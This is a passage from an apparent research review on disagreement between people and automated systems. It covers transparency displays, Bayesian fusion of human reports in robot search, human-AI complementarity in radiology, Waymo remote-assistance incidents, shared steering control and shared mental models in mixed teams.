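Measuring confidence and trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting what people accepted and rejected. In the first ship experiment, the correlation between students' trust in the computer and how often they followed it was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation between students.

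### A displayed reading is not always a noticed one

All of these displays depend on people looking at them and understanding them. In one flight simulator experiment, 30 pilots each flew eight descents with automation that proposed actions for them to approve. Every descent contained a conflict. Sometimes the instructions from air traffic control included incompatible goals, and sometimes the automation carried out reasonable instructions inappropriately.

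The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They were worst at spotting problems in how it carried out the instructions, and were most likely to miss these when it did more than they expected. The researchers blamed poor feedback from the automation combined with the difficulty of predicting what it would do next.

This is a problem for measuring disagreement as well as for flying. A record of the pilots' approvals would show agreement with the automation, but in many cases the pilots had not realised there was anything to object to.

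Letting people control the display doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports two new experiments, with 73 and 88 participants, who could choose on each mission whether to see the computer's calculations. They chose to see them on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, though opening the extra display carried no penalty and caused no clutter. In the second experiment, 24% of participants never opened it.

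People chose to see the calculations more often on missions they found difficult, but not when the researchers raised the financial penalty for a mistake. Having the choice didn't improve their decisions compared with always or never seeing the calculations. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may be poor judges of when they need more information. An operator who trusts a faulty transmitter has no particular reason to open a screen that would expose the fault.

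The same group's earlier experiments suggest that a fuller display also doesn't protect people from the effects of time pressure or a second task, both of which operators in real plants often face.

### Control rooms and vehicles

Most of these participants were students or other beginners, and trained operators might use the information better. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites experiments in which experts supervised automated driving, navigated ships or controlled nuclear power plants, and reports that the experts generally performed better with more transparency. Their improvement could still have come mainly from accepting correct advice, as it did among the students.

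*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 47 participants dealt with faults and alarms either with or without the AI. It detected abnormal conditions and recommended procedures, including specific values to set, so it gave operators much more than sensor readings.

The support improved performance and reduced workload, but its effect on situation awareness is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, awareness increased in the scenarios tested. According to its introduction, the system might reduce awareness and encourage over-reliance. Both could be true if people could follow a fault more easily when the AI was working well but were less prepared to notice its mistakes.

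Abbas and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that identified abnormal procedures in a nuclear plant. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. These results don't show what operators would do if the system identified the wrong procedure. To find out, researchers could corrupt one of the system's sensor inputs, show some operators the raw readings with the recommendation and others only the recommendation, and count how many in each group refused to follow it.

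## Does a controller decide better when it is given what people observe?

The controller in Wen's separator never receives the operator's gauge reading. But robotics researchers have been building controllers that use human observations for at least 20 years, and in one well-documented experiment a search robot found more targets with human reports than without them. How much human reports help in other tasks depends largely on whether the person has information the machine lacks.

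In *Adaptive human sensor model in sensor networks*, Kaupp, Makarenko and colleagues (2005) treated people as information sources that submit raw observations, which the software then converts into probabilities. As with any sensor, the software needs an error model for a person, which gives the chance of each possible report for each possible state of the world.

### Turning a phrase into evidence

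Suppose a robot is looking for a traffic cone and gives a 10% probability to its being behind Wall 2. An operator then reports, "Something is behind Wall 2." According to the error model, the operator would send this message 80% of the time if the cone were there and 5% of the time if it weren't. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

The robot drives over and its camera detects nothing. If the camera misses 20% of cones and never gives a false alarm, the probability falls to

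(0.64 × 0.20) / (0.64 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 1) = 0.26

The robot uses the same rule for the phrase and the camera reading, so only the error model distinguishes the person from the camera. The result depends heavily on that model. If the operator sends false reports 20% of the time instead of the assumed 5%, the message should have raised the probability to only 31%.

A real cone could be anywhere on the floor, so the software needs the chance of each phrase at every position *x*. Ahmed, Sample and colleagues (2011), in *Categorical Soft Data Fusion via Variational Bayesian Importance Sampling*, used the softmax function:

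P(phrase *j* | *x*) = *e*<sup>*w*<sub>*j*</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>*j*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *e*<sup>*w*<sub>*k*</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>*k*</sub></sup>

Researchers estimate separate settings, *w* and *b*, for each phrase from examples of how people describe known positions. The chance of hearing "nearby" then falls smoothly with distance as the chance of hearing "far" rises.

In one of the paper's examples, an object lies somewhere on an east–west line through a marker. The robot's estimate is 1.5 m west of the marker, with a standard deviation of 2 m. When the operator reports "near west", the estimate moves to 3.4 m west and the standard deviation falls to about 1 m. In a second example, the robot's estimate is 9 m west and the operator reports "near east". The estimate jumps 11 m, to 2.1 m east, and the standard deviation again falls to about 1 m, so the robot becomes more certain even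 though the report strongly conflicts with its earlier estimate.

This happens because the softmax model allows for blurred boundaries between neighbouring phrases but assigns almost no probability to an outright mistake. The robot's initial estimate put the probability that the object was east of the marker below 0.1%. If operators sent this message by mistake even 1% of the time, a mistake would be more than ten times as likely as the object being there. Ahmed and colleagues had some reason to let the report override the robot's initial estimates, which were sometimes wrong. But a controller in a plant should probably flag such a conflict before accepting either the report or its own estimate.

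### Searching with and without human reports

Ahmed and colleagues tested their method with a robot that searched an indoor area of 5 by 10.5 metres for five traffic cones hidden behind walls. Its camera could detect a cone only within a metre. An operator outside the area could see a small part of it directly and received a picture from the robot's camera every second. The operator couldn't steer the robot, but could send it messages built from menus, such as "Nothing is behind Wall 3".

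With these messages, the robot found all five cones in under 15 minutes in two missions. In a third, it found four in 15 minutes and the last after 21, because it had trouble getting round obstacles. In the best run without messages, it found two cones in 15 minutes and three after 20. The operator still confirmed each detection in that run, so the messages about location probably account for most of the difference.

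Three missions are too few to show how large the benefit usually is, but the records show how it arose. In the first mission, a series of messages raised the probability the robot assigned to the back of Wall 2, where it then found a cone. Without the messages, that probability stayed very low and the robot never found the cone.

The operator sent an average of 61 messages per mission, many of them repeats. The software gave less weight to messages containing "something", which could refer to any of the missing cones, so the operator kept sending them to change the robot's estimate. The software treated each repeat as new evidence. In the earlier example, a second identical message would raise the probability from 64% to 97%, even if the operator hadn't looked again. Repetition helped here because the operator was right, but a mistaken operator could have made the robot's estimate worse in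 the same way.

Ahmed, Sample and Campbell (2013), in *Bayesian Multicategorical Soft Data Fusion for Human–Robot Collaboration*, concluded from search missions that people can be "highly informative sensors" if the software models their reports properly. Seo and Kia (2023), in *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization*, propose using people's reports to make up for automatic trackers that fail to detect a target. But people also misidentify things. In the example in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association* (2021), a person helping a robot look for interesting rocks may pick out the wrong rock or describe the right one ambiguously. A robot that treats such reports as correct may find it harder to locate the rocks. Asking the person to check every report would cause delays and extra work.

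### Choosing when to ask

A robot can limit the work by asking only when it expects an answer to save more time than asking takes. Suppose it estimates a 60% probability that the cone is behind Wall 1 and a 40% probability that it is behind Wall 2, and each wall takes a minute to search. Starting with Wall 1 would waste an average of 0.4 × 60 = 24 seconds. A perfectly reliable answer would save those 24 seconds, so the robot should ask only if asking takes less time than that. If its estimate for Wall 1 were 95%, an answer would save an average of only three seconds.

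*Decision-theoretic human-robot communication* (Kaupp and Makarenko, 2008) applied this kind of calculation to what robots and people should tell each other. *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion* (Kaupp, 2008) tested it in a navigation task, where the robot asked for help only when the expected benefit of an observation outweighed the drawbacks of asking for it. The robot did better than under ordinary remote control, where the operator drives it continuously, and the operator had less work. The comparison doesn't show how much the operator's answers improved the robot's own decisions.

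*Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (Burks, Loefgren and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot "cop" that chases a "robber" through several rooms while a person watches security cameras. At every step, the robot chooses a movement and a question together, such as moving east and asking whether the robber is in front of the fern. Its plan assumes that the person will always answer. Burks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding "no answer" as a possible result.

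### What people know that the machine doesn't

The operator could see places that the search robot's camera couldn't. In many other tasks, the person and the machine look at the same thing, so the person may have little to add.

Hemmer and colleagues, who study this problem in human-AI teams, define success strictly. As *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains their definition, a team achieves complementary performance only if

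team's error < min(person's error, AI's error)

A human-AI team has to perform better than either the person or the AI would alone. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Hemmer and colleagues identify differences in information and differences in ability as two possible sources of such a gain.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was the better of the two, involving a person often reduced performance.

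One reason is that people and AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier separator example, adding the gauge reading to the transmitter's made the estimate slightly more precise because their errors were unrelated. If the correlation between those errors had been 0.5, the best weight for the gauge reading would have been zero. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions for predictions and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on various real forecasting problems. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

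The largest test of private information, which one party knows and the other doesn't, comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to judge old chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, a model from 2019, used only the X-ray.

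Clinical history can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is likely to be pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

The researchers measured how far each radiologist's probability was from the verdict of five chest specialists. Seeing the patient's history reduced this distance by 4%. Seeing the AI's probabilities had no significant effect on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

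The 4% may partly reflect how the researchers defined a correct answer. The five specialists had read the clinical history too, so radiologists who also saw it were more likely to agree with them, whether or not it made their readings more accurate. A separate analysis in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using blood test results as the standard. It compared radiologists' written reports with the predictions of five AI models that read the same kind of X-ray. For every model, the reports and the predictions each contained useful information that the other lacked.

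Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how well a machine could do if it were given a radiologist's opinion. They used a simple statistical formula to combine the AI's probability with one from a radiologist who had seen the patient's history but not the AI's answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85 alone and the formula scored 0.88. This is fairly direct evidence that a machine can decide better when it receives a person's judgement, though the gain is small and probably slightly overstated, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same cases they scored it on.

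### Who should combine the two sources?

The radiologists who saw both the history and the AI's probabilities had everything the formula had, but they combined it badly. Agarwal and colleagues described their reasoning with the equation

log(final odds) = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its answer should change the odds. A person who combined independent evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1. The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, but their *b* was only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 50%, and the AI's answer favours disease by a factor of 10. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the probability should rise to 91%. With a *b* of 0.26, it rises to only 65%.

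The radiologists also showed a form of correlation neglect, because they treated the AI's answer as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray. They therefore adjusted their assessments too little when the AI's answer added new information and too much when it reflected only what they had already seen.

These errors explain how an accurate AI could have almost no effect on average. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by the effect their model predicted the AI would have on them.

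| Predicted effect of seeing the AI's answer | Share of assessments | Actual change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Unclear | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Harm | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

The large improvement in a quarter of assessments almost exactly cancelled the smaller losses in the rest.

Guo and colleagues offer a way to measure how much information people leave unused. They define the value that new information *V* adds to somebody's existing decisions *D* as

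added value = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

where *R* is the best average result that a perfect reasoner could achieve with the information in brackets. If the separator's operator simply copied the level from the controller's screen, the report would add nothing to the controller's decisions, however accurate it was.

One experiment tested the measure by asking 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Half of the AI conditions used a model with access to two features whose meaning the researchers had disguised from participants. The other model lacked those features but was about equally accurate. In theory, the first model could have reduced people's errors by 2.6 percentage points more than the second. The actual difference was about 0.3 points, but it rose to 1.6 points when the display highlighted the features that gave the model information people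 lacked.

Their analysis of an earlier experiment on deepfake videos supports the same conclusion. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. The decisions of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only 30%, so they would have done much better by following the AI every time.

This evidence favours letting the machine combine the person's report with its own information, provided that the person reports before seeing the machine's answer. But this could change what people report. Agarwal and colleagues point out that radiologists might respond strategically if they knew a formula would process their opinions, for example by exaggerating to make up for a low weight. The search robot's operator did something similar by repeating messages.

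Another option is to divide the cases between the person and the machine. Given how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would usually send each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Radiologists would decide up to about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer. In simulations in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022), the more the person's information overlapped with the machine's, the less it helped to combine them on a single case and the more it helped to divide the cases. The separator's operator and controller use different instruments, so they would probably gain more from combining their information than from dividing the cases.

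### Driverless cars that ask for help

Driverless taxis on public roads already use people's observations. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle in driverless operation. The car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes. At Waymo, the largest American operator, "fleet response" agents answer queries that the software sends about unclear situations, and can also suggest where the car should go. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

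On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

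Waymo has not published the length of the queue, but a made-up example shows how quickly one can grow. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 35 questions a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a car that sends a question will wait five minutes for the answer.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a public hearing that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services during the delays. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the surge had also made it slower to answer its phone line for emergency crews.

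Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But the software did contribute, because it decided when to ask. Each car's question may have been sensible by itself, but the questions had a common cause, so the agents had to confirm much the same fact over and over while the delays grew worse for everybody. A rule like Kaupp's would have needed to count the length of the queue against asking.

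Waymo responded by sending information about power cuts to the whole fleet, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars still receive an observation from outside, but once instead of thousands of times. This wouldn't solve every such problem. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the stranded cars were blocking one another. Answering each car separately may not clear such a jam, because one car has to move before another can.

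### A wrong answer beside a school bus

A quick answer can also be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop.

Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB published these facts in a preliminary report in March and has not yet determined the cause.

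The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) attributes the question to the other cars, while the NTSB's own account gives only the order of events. If the newspaper is right, the car became less certain of a correct observation because other drivers were breaking the law.

Either way, the car was behaving correctly before it received the human's answer. Suppose it was 90% sure that the bus's signals were active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active should fall to about 8%. That is still too high if passing a bus that is loading children is a thousand times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, because the car should then pass only when the probability is below 0.1%. A single "No" would justify passing only if agents were wrong less than about once in 9,000 answers.

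Waymo's software may not weigh answers in this way, and the NTSB has not reported how often agents are wrong. But the calculation suggests that an answer that permits a dangerous action needs much stronger support than one that forbids it. The car could have asked a second agent or waited for the stop arms to fold away.

The question also made an error harder to spot, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. If the question had been what the stop arms were doing, the car could have compared the agent's answer directly with its own camera images.

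The January case shows that a software update can't prevent a mistake when a car is designed to act on a remote agent's answer and that answer is wrong. It isn't evidence that human answers caused most of Waymo's problems with school buses. Officials in Texas had already counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software. The published accounts of those earlier incidents don't mention remote agents.

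### When an answer is worth having

A human observation should improve a controller's decision if the person knows something the sensors miss, the controller uses a realistic estimate of how often the person is wrong, and the observation arrives before the controller has to act. The separator's operator could know something the sensors miss, because the gauge glass works independently of the transmitter. Estimating the error rate would take some effort, since somebody would have to record how often the glass was dirty or the operator misread it. Time is less of a problem at the separator than on the road, because the operator in Wen's simulation had several minutes before the valve failed, which would usually be long enough to read a gauge and type in a number.

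The controller also needs something safe to do while it waits. Staying still beside the school bus was the right choice and took only a few seconds, but cars that stayed still during the power cut were blocking the streets.

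## Why do disagreements remain when both see the same things, and do shared mental models remove them?

Sharing observations can settle a disagreement only if the two parties started with different information. A person and a controller can see the same lane, obstacle or pair of aircraft and still choose different actions, because they have different goals or because the problem has more than one good solution. Researchers who study human teams often recommend shared mental models here, but it is less clear how well these work when one team member is a machine.

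### One steering wheel, two preferred paths

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes two ways for a driver and an automated system to divide the steering. In traded control they take turns, so the car steers itself while the driver supervises and takes over when necessary. In shared control they steer at the same time. The paper concentrates on haptic shared control, in which a controller applies a turning force, or torque, to the steering wheel that the driver can feel and push against. Carmakers already sell simple versions as lane-keeping assistance.

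This arrangement can produce an action conflict even if every sensor works perfectly. Suppose the controller aims for the centre of the lane, but a driver who is passing a lorry wants to be 0.3 m further from it. In this invented example, the controller applies 2 newton-metres of torque for every metre between the car and the controller's path. To stay on their own path, the driver has to hold the wheel against a torque of

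2 × (distance between the two paths) = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 newton-metres

The formula contains only the two preferred paths, so its result would not change if the driver saw the controller's estimate of the car's position or if that estimate were more accurate.

An engineer could halve the torque by making the controller half as strong, but the driver would then get half as much help when the car drifted by accident. The engineer could instead move the controller's path towards the driver's. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that De Jonge and colleagues reduced conflict this way, by adjusting the path after every trial. Their participants operated equipment remotely rather than driving. If a car's controller moved its path halfway towards the driver's each time they passed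 a lorry, the torque would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 newton-metres the second time and 0.15 the third.

A controller that adapts like this learns the driver's bad habits along with the good ones. If the driver regularly cuts a bend too close to the kerb, the controller will move its own path towards the kerb and gradually apply less torque to resist the mistake. The driver and the controller will then agree more, but the car will be no safer. An adaptive controller therefore needs a limit on how far its path can move.

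De Winter and his co-authors disagree with one another about whether drivers should share control. One argues that sharing control keeps drivers involved and able to catch the automation's errors, while another argues that traded control would improve road safety more. They compromise by proposing that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. If the main purpose is to keep the driver involved, removing all conflict may be a mistake, because the driver learns from the torque that the controller would steer differently.

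Software can also combine the two parties' commands before they reach the wheels, usually as a weighted average:

combined command = *K*<sub>H</sub> × person's command + *K*<sub>R</sub> × controller's command

Trautman (2016) points out in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* that the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. Suppose a robot's operator and its controller both see an obstacle straight ahead. The operator steers a metre to the left of it and the controller steers a metre to the right. If the two commands are averaged with equal weights, the robot drives into the obstacle.

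Trautman instead considers several possible routes for each party and chooses the most probable combination. In a simplified example, the operator probably wants to go left (60%) but might accept right (40%), while the controller slightly prefers right (55%) to left (45%). The probability that both go left is 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27, and that both go right is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, so the robot goes left. Averaging their first choices would ignore that the controller's second choice was almost as good.

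The weakness of this method is that it needs a joint probability model of the operator, the robot and everything around them, which nobody has in advance. Trautman illustrates the method with thought experiments, not trials with people. In one, an inattentive driver looks up, panics and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. The software gives that path almost no probability, so it ignores the driver. This is right in the example, but the software would also ignore a driver who had a good reason to swerve if its model did not include that reason.

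### When the controller misreads the operator's purpose

The lorry driver could in principle tell the car which path they preferred, but operators of a remote robot often have purposes they never state, and software has to infer them. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, the switching software compared the robot's movement with what a planning program would have chosen to reach the current goal. When the difference grew large, the software treated this as a sign that whoever was driving was doing badly, and switched control between the operator and the robot's own navigation.

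However, the same difference can have opposite meanings. A robot makes no progress towards its goal when it stands idle while the operator does something else, or when the operator is backing it out of a corner. Taking over would help in the first case but could cause a collision in the second. The researchers had written a rule for reversing, but none for an operator who left the planned path to read a hazard sign or see it in better light.

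Twelve volunteers drove a real robot through a university building to look for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. When only the operator could switch control between operator and software, there were an average of 9.08 switches per run. When the software could also switch control, the average was 15.08. The software made 3.42 of those switches, so the operators must have made about 11.7, more than they had made without it. They were probably taking back control that they hadn't wanted to give up, and several complained that the software was intrusive.

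The runs also took slightly longer with the software (349.5 seconds compared with 327.9), but the difference was not statistically significant. Runs in which the software switched more often tended to be slower. The researchers acknowledge that either the conflicts slowed people down or the software intervened more for operators who were already struggling.

Panagopoulos and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, then gave the software two kinds of information about the operator. A webcam tracked the angle of the operator's head to estimate whether they were watching the screen. A program inferred which of several known places the operator was driving the robot toward, based on the robot's direction and its distance from each. If the operator seemed to be exploring one of those places, the software left them in control. Thirteen people tried the old and new versions in a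 simulated disaster site.

| Average per run | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by the operators | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Changes of control | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The paper gives a *p* value of 0.23 for collisions, but its test statistic gives about 0.023, so the 0.23 looks like a misprint. The researchers attribute most of the collisions to struggles for control in tight spaces, where operators tried to steer round obstacles while the software kept switching.

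So conflict roughly halved although neither party received a better reading of the robot's surroundings. The experiment can't show whether the operator's purpose or their attention mattered more, because the researchers added both at once. The conflict counts also depend on the judgement of the people counting. The software chose from a list of places the researchers already knew to be interesting, so an operator who stopped to examine something unexpected might still have come into conflict with it. Even with the list, four or five conflicts per run remained.

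Other researchers have tried rules that don't depend on guessing the operator's purpose. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe a scheme by Owan and colleagues in which control switches only if one party proposes the change and the other consents. That should stop the endless switching, but it would also stop the software from taking over when the operator had looked away from the screen, unless the rule made an exception.

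### Rejecting your own solution

Air traffic controllers all want to keep aircraft apart, so their disagreements with automated advice can't easily come from a difference in purpose. At high altitude, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If they are on course to come closer, a controller can usually prevent it in several ways, such as turning one left, turning the other right, or slowing one down. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) asked whether controllers would accept a computer's solution more readily if it matched their own.

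Sixteen people from an air traffic control centre at Shannon in Ireland took part, most of them working controllers and three trainees. They first solved a set of traffic problems without help. About two weeks later they faced the same problems, rotated and with new place names so that participants wouldn't recognise them. This time a supposed computer aid recommended a solution, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

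People, not an algorithm, had produced the advice. Half of it replayed the participant's own solutions from the first session. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which also worked but used a different aircraft, type of instruction or direction. None of the participants recognised their own work.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
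| Average time to respond | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |

Both kinds of advice were safe and appeared on the same display, so missing information can't explain the gap of 18 percentage points. People were more willing to accept a solution they might have chosen themselves.

More surprisingly, people turned down 25% of their own replayed solutions (64 of 256). A replay of someone's own decision is about as close a match as a machine could offer, so this suggests a limit to how much disagreement any designer could remove by making a machine reason like its user.

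One of two explanations Westin investigated was that people don't solve the same problem the same way every time. Each participant had met every problem four times in the first session, so Westin could check how consistent they were. They were consistent about broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of the other or behind it, but much less consistent about details, such as whether to turn an aircraft left or right and by how many degrees. A replay could therefore match a person's general approach and still differ from what they would have done that day.

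The other explanation was that controllers were prejudiced against machines. In a separate experiment, Westin told five experienced air traffic controllers that some advice came from a computer and some from a colleague. In questionnaires, they said they slightly preferred the human adviser, but the source made no clear difference to which advice they accepted. With only five people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest prejudice.

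The amount of traffic mattered as much as whose solution it was. Participants accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suspects they evaluated the advice less thoroughly when they were busy. If so, the higher agreement in heavy traffic is not an improvement, because it came from having less time to check the advice.

A third experiment tested whether a more informative display would help. Nine trainees used two versions. The simpler one marked which headings were safe for an aircraft at its current speed. The fuller one covered both heading and speed, and showed more clearly how the two aircraft affected each other. The trainees understood the fuller display better. They again accepted slightly more of the advice that matched their own solutions, and which display they used made no detectable difference to this.

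With the fuller display, the trainees used speed changes more often to solve the problems. Westin had recorded their "own" solutions with the simpler display, so the trainees may no longer have chosen some of them. Showing people more may not bring them into line with a machine, because better information can also show them an option they prefer to the machine's.

Westin warns that people could accept advice from a system that imitates their style regardless of how well it performs. The experiments couldn't measure this danger because all the advice worked. A fairer test of personalised advice would include some unsafe solutions in the user's style and count how many people accepted them.

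### How a shared mental model is supposed to help

How a person solves problems depends partly on their mental model, and team members with similar models should be able to coordinate with little discussion. For instance, two experienced operators at the separator see the transmitter's reading rise while the level in the gauge glass stays the same. Both suspect sand. One goes to flush the transmitter, expecting the other to hold the valve steady, and the other does so without being asked.

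Shared mental models would reduce some of the conflicts described above more than others. Similar models of the task should reduce interpretation conflicts, such as when the software classified an operator reading a sign as driving badly. Similar models of each other should reduce the action conflicts that come from surprise. But the driver beside the lorry could know exactly how the lane-keeping controller works, predict its torque perfectly and still want to be 0.3 m further over.

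A similarity score based on ratings of concepts can mislead, as an invented example shows. Two operators rate ten pairs of concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related). They give identical ratings to nine pairs (7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1). The tenth pair is "oil density" and "transmitter reading", which one rates 6 and the other rates 1.

Their ratings have a correlation of 0.78, which looks like a well-matched team, and on most days their models would lead them to the same conclusion. They would probably reach different conclusions when a lighter crude arrives and the transmitter starts to read low, because only one of them will suspect the transmitter.

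A perfect correlation between two people's mental models doesn't prove that the models are good. The operator at Texas City expected the level in the tower to fall as the tower warmed up. A colleague with the same expectation would also have thought the false readings were normal, and the two would have agreed without discussion.

Much research on human teams links shared understanding with performance, according to the review of earlier work in *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021). This link doesn't establish which causes which. Shared understanding of the task may help teams do well, or working together successfully may lead them to understand the task in the same way.

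Training is the obvious way to build similar models. Samantha Dubrow, who studies teams at the company Aptima, proposes training people and machines together. She cites Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), who had people and robots switch roles during training so that each would learn what the other's job requires by doing it. At the separator, an operator could spend an hour setting the valve with only the transmitter to go by, as the controller has to, and would soon find out how misleading a fouled transmitter can be. The controller benefits from the switch only if it can learn from watching the operator do its job, which a basic level loop can't.

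Dubrow also suggests teaching people to take the machine's perspective, and choosing people who tolerate ambiguity and are inclined to trust. Choosing people for their trust might reduce disagreement for the wrong reason, since they may also accept more of the machine's mistakes.

### Do mixed teams need a shared understanding?

McNeese and colleagues compared human, AI and mixed teams in NeoCITIES, a simulation of a city's emergency services. Three players control the police, fire and hazardous-materials units and send vehicles to incidents. Some incidents need several vehicles in a particular order. A tanker collision, for example, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. The researchers recruited 60 people online and ran ten teams of each type: three people, two people and one AI agent, one person and two agents, and three agents.

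The AI-only teams scored highest, the two kinds of mixed team came next with similar scores, and the all-human teams scored lowest. The people's opinions of their teams ran the other way. On a scale from 0 to 100 for perceived team cognition, which covers things like shared knowledge, trust and mutual understanding of roles, all-human teams averaged 74.82. Teams with one agent averaged 43.78 and teams with two averaged 43. (The paper's abstract describes the mixed teams as 58% below the all-human ones. They scored about 58% *of* the all-human figure, which is about 42% below it.)

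In the researchers' statistical model, teams with higher ratings for interaction had significantly lower scores, but this may reflect differences between types of team rather than show that shared understanding is useless or harmful. The model pooled all 30 teams that included people. The all-human teams had the highest ratings and the lowest scores, so pooling the three types of team would tend to produce a negative relationship even if better understanding helped within every type. To find out whether it helps, the researchers would have to compare teams with the same mixture of people and agents.

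The ratings were also bound to fall when an agent joined, because the questionnaire asked whether teammates were good listeners and expressed their opinions, and the agents could neither send nor read chat messages. The agents also had far more practice. One AI model had learned all three roles over 200,000 rounds of simulation, whereas the people had read a training page and then played for 25 minutes. Replacing a beginner with an expert would probably raise a team's score even if the teammates didn't understand each other.

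McNeese and colleagues also reported that mixed teams had better team situation awareness than all-human ones. But they measured it by whether the right vehicles reached an incident in the right order and close together in time. This is a reasonable measure of coordination, but it doesn't show what any player knew about the incident or whether two players understood it the same way.

The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* describes research on remotely piloted aircraft that found the opposite. Teams that included a synthetic agent scored lower on coordinated awareness than all-human teams. The review attributes this to the agents' failure to anticipate what teammates needed, especially when something unexpected happened. The two findings may be compatible. An agent that has practised a fixed task many thousands of times can fit in well without understanding its teammates,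 as long as the task stays the same. When an unexpected obstacle appears, its teammates need information or help that the routine doesn't provide.

Newer agents built on large language models can exchange messages with people and try to infer what those people believe, want or intend. Psychologists call the ability to make such inferences theory of mind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested both abilities in a game where a person and an agent made burgers together in a shared kitchen. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI.

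Each of the 68 participants played with two versions of the agent. One version used the person's past actions and messages to infer what they were trying to do, and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. The other version lacked this ability. Each participant was also in one of four groups that differed in who could send messages, from nobody to both players.

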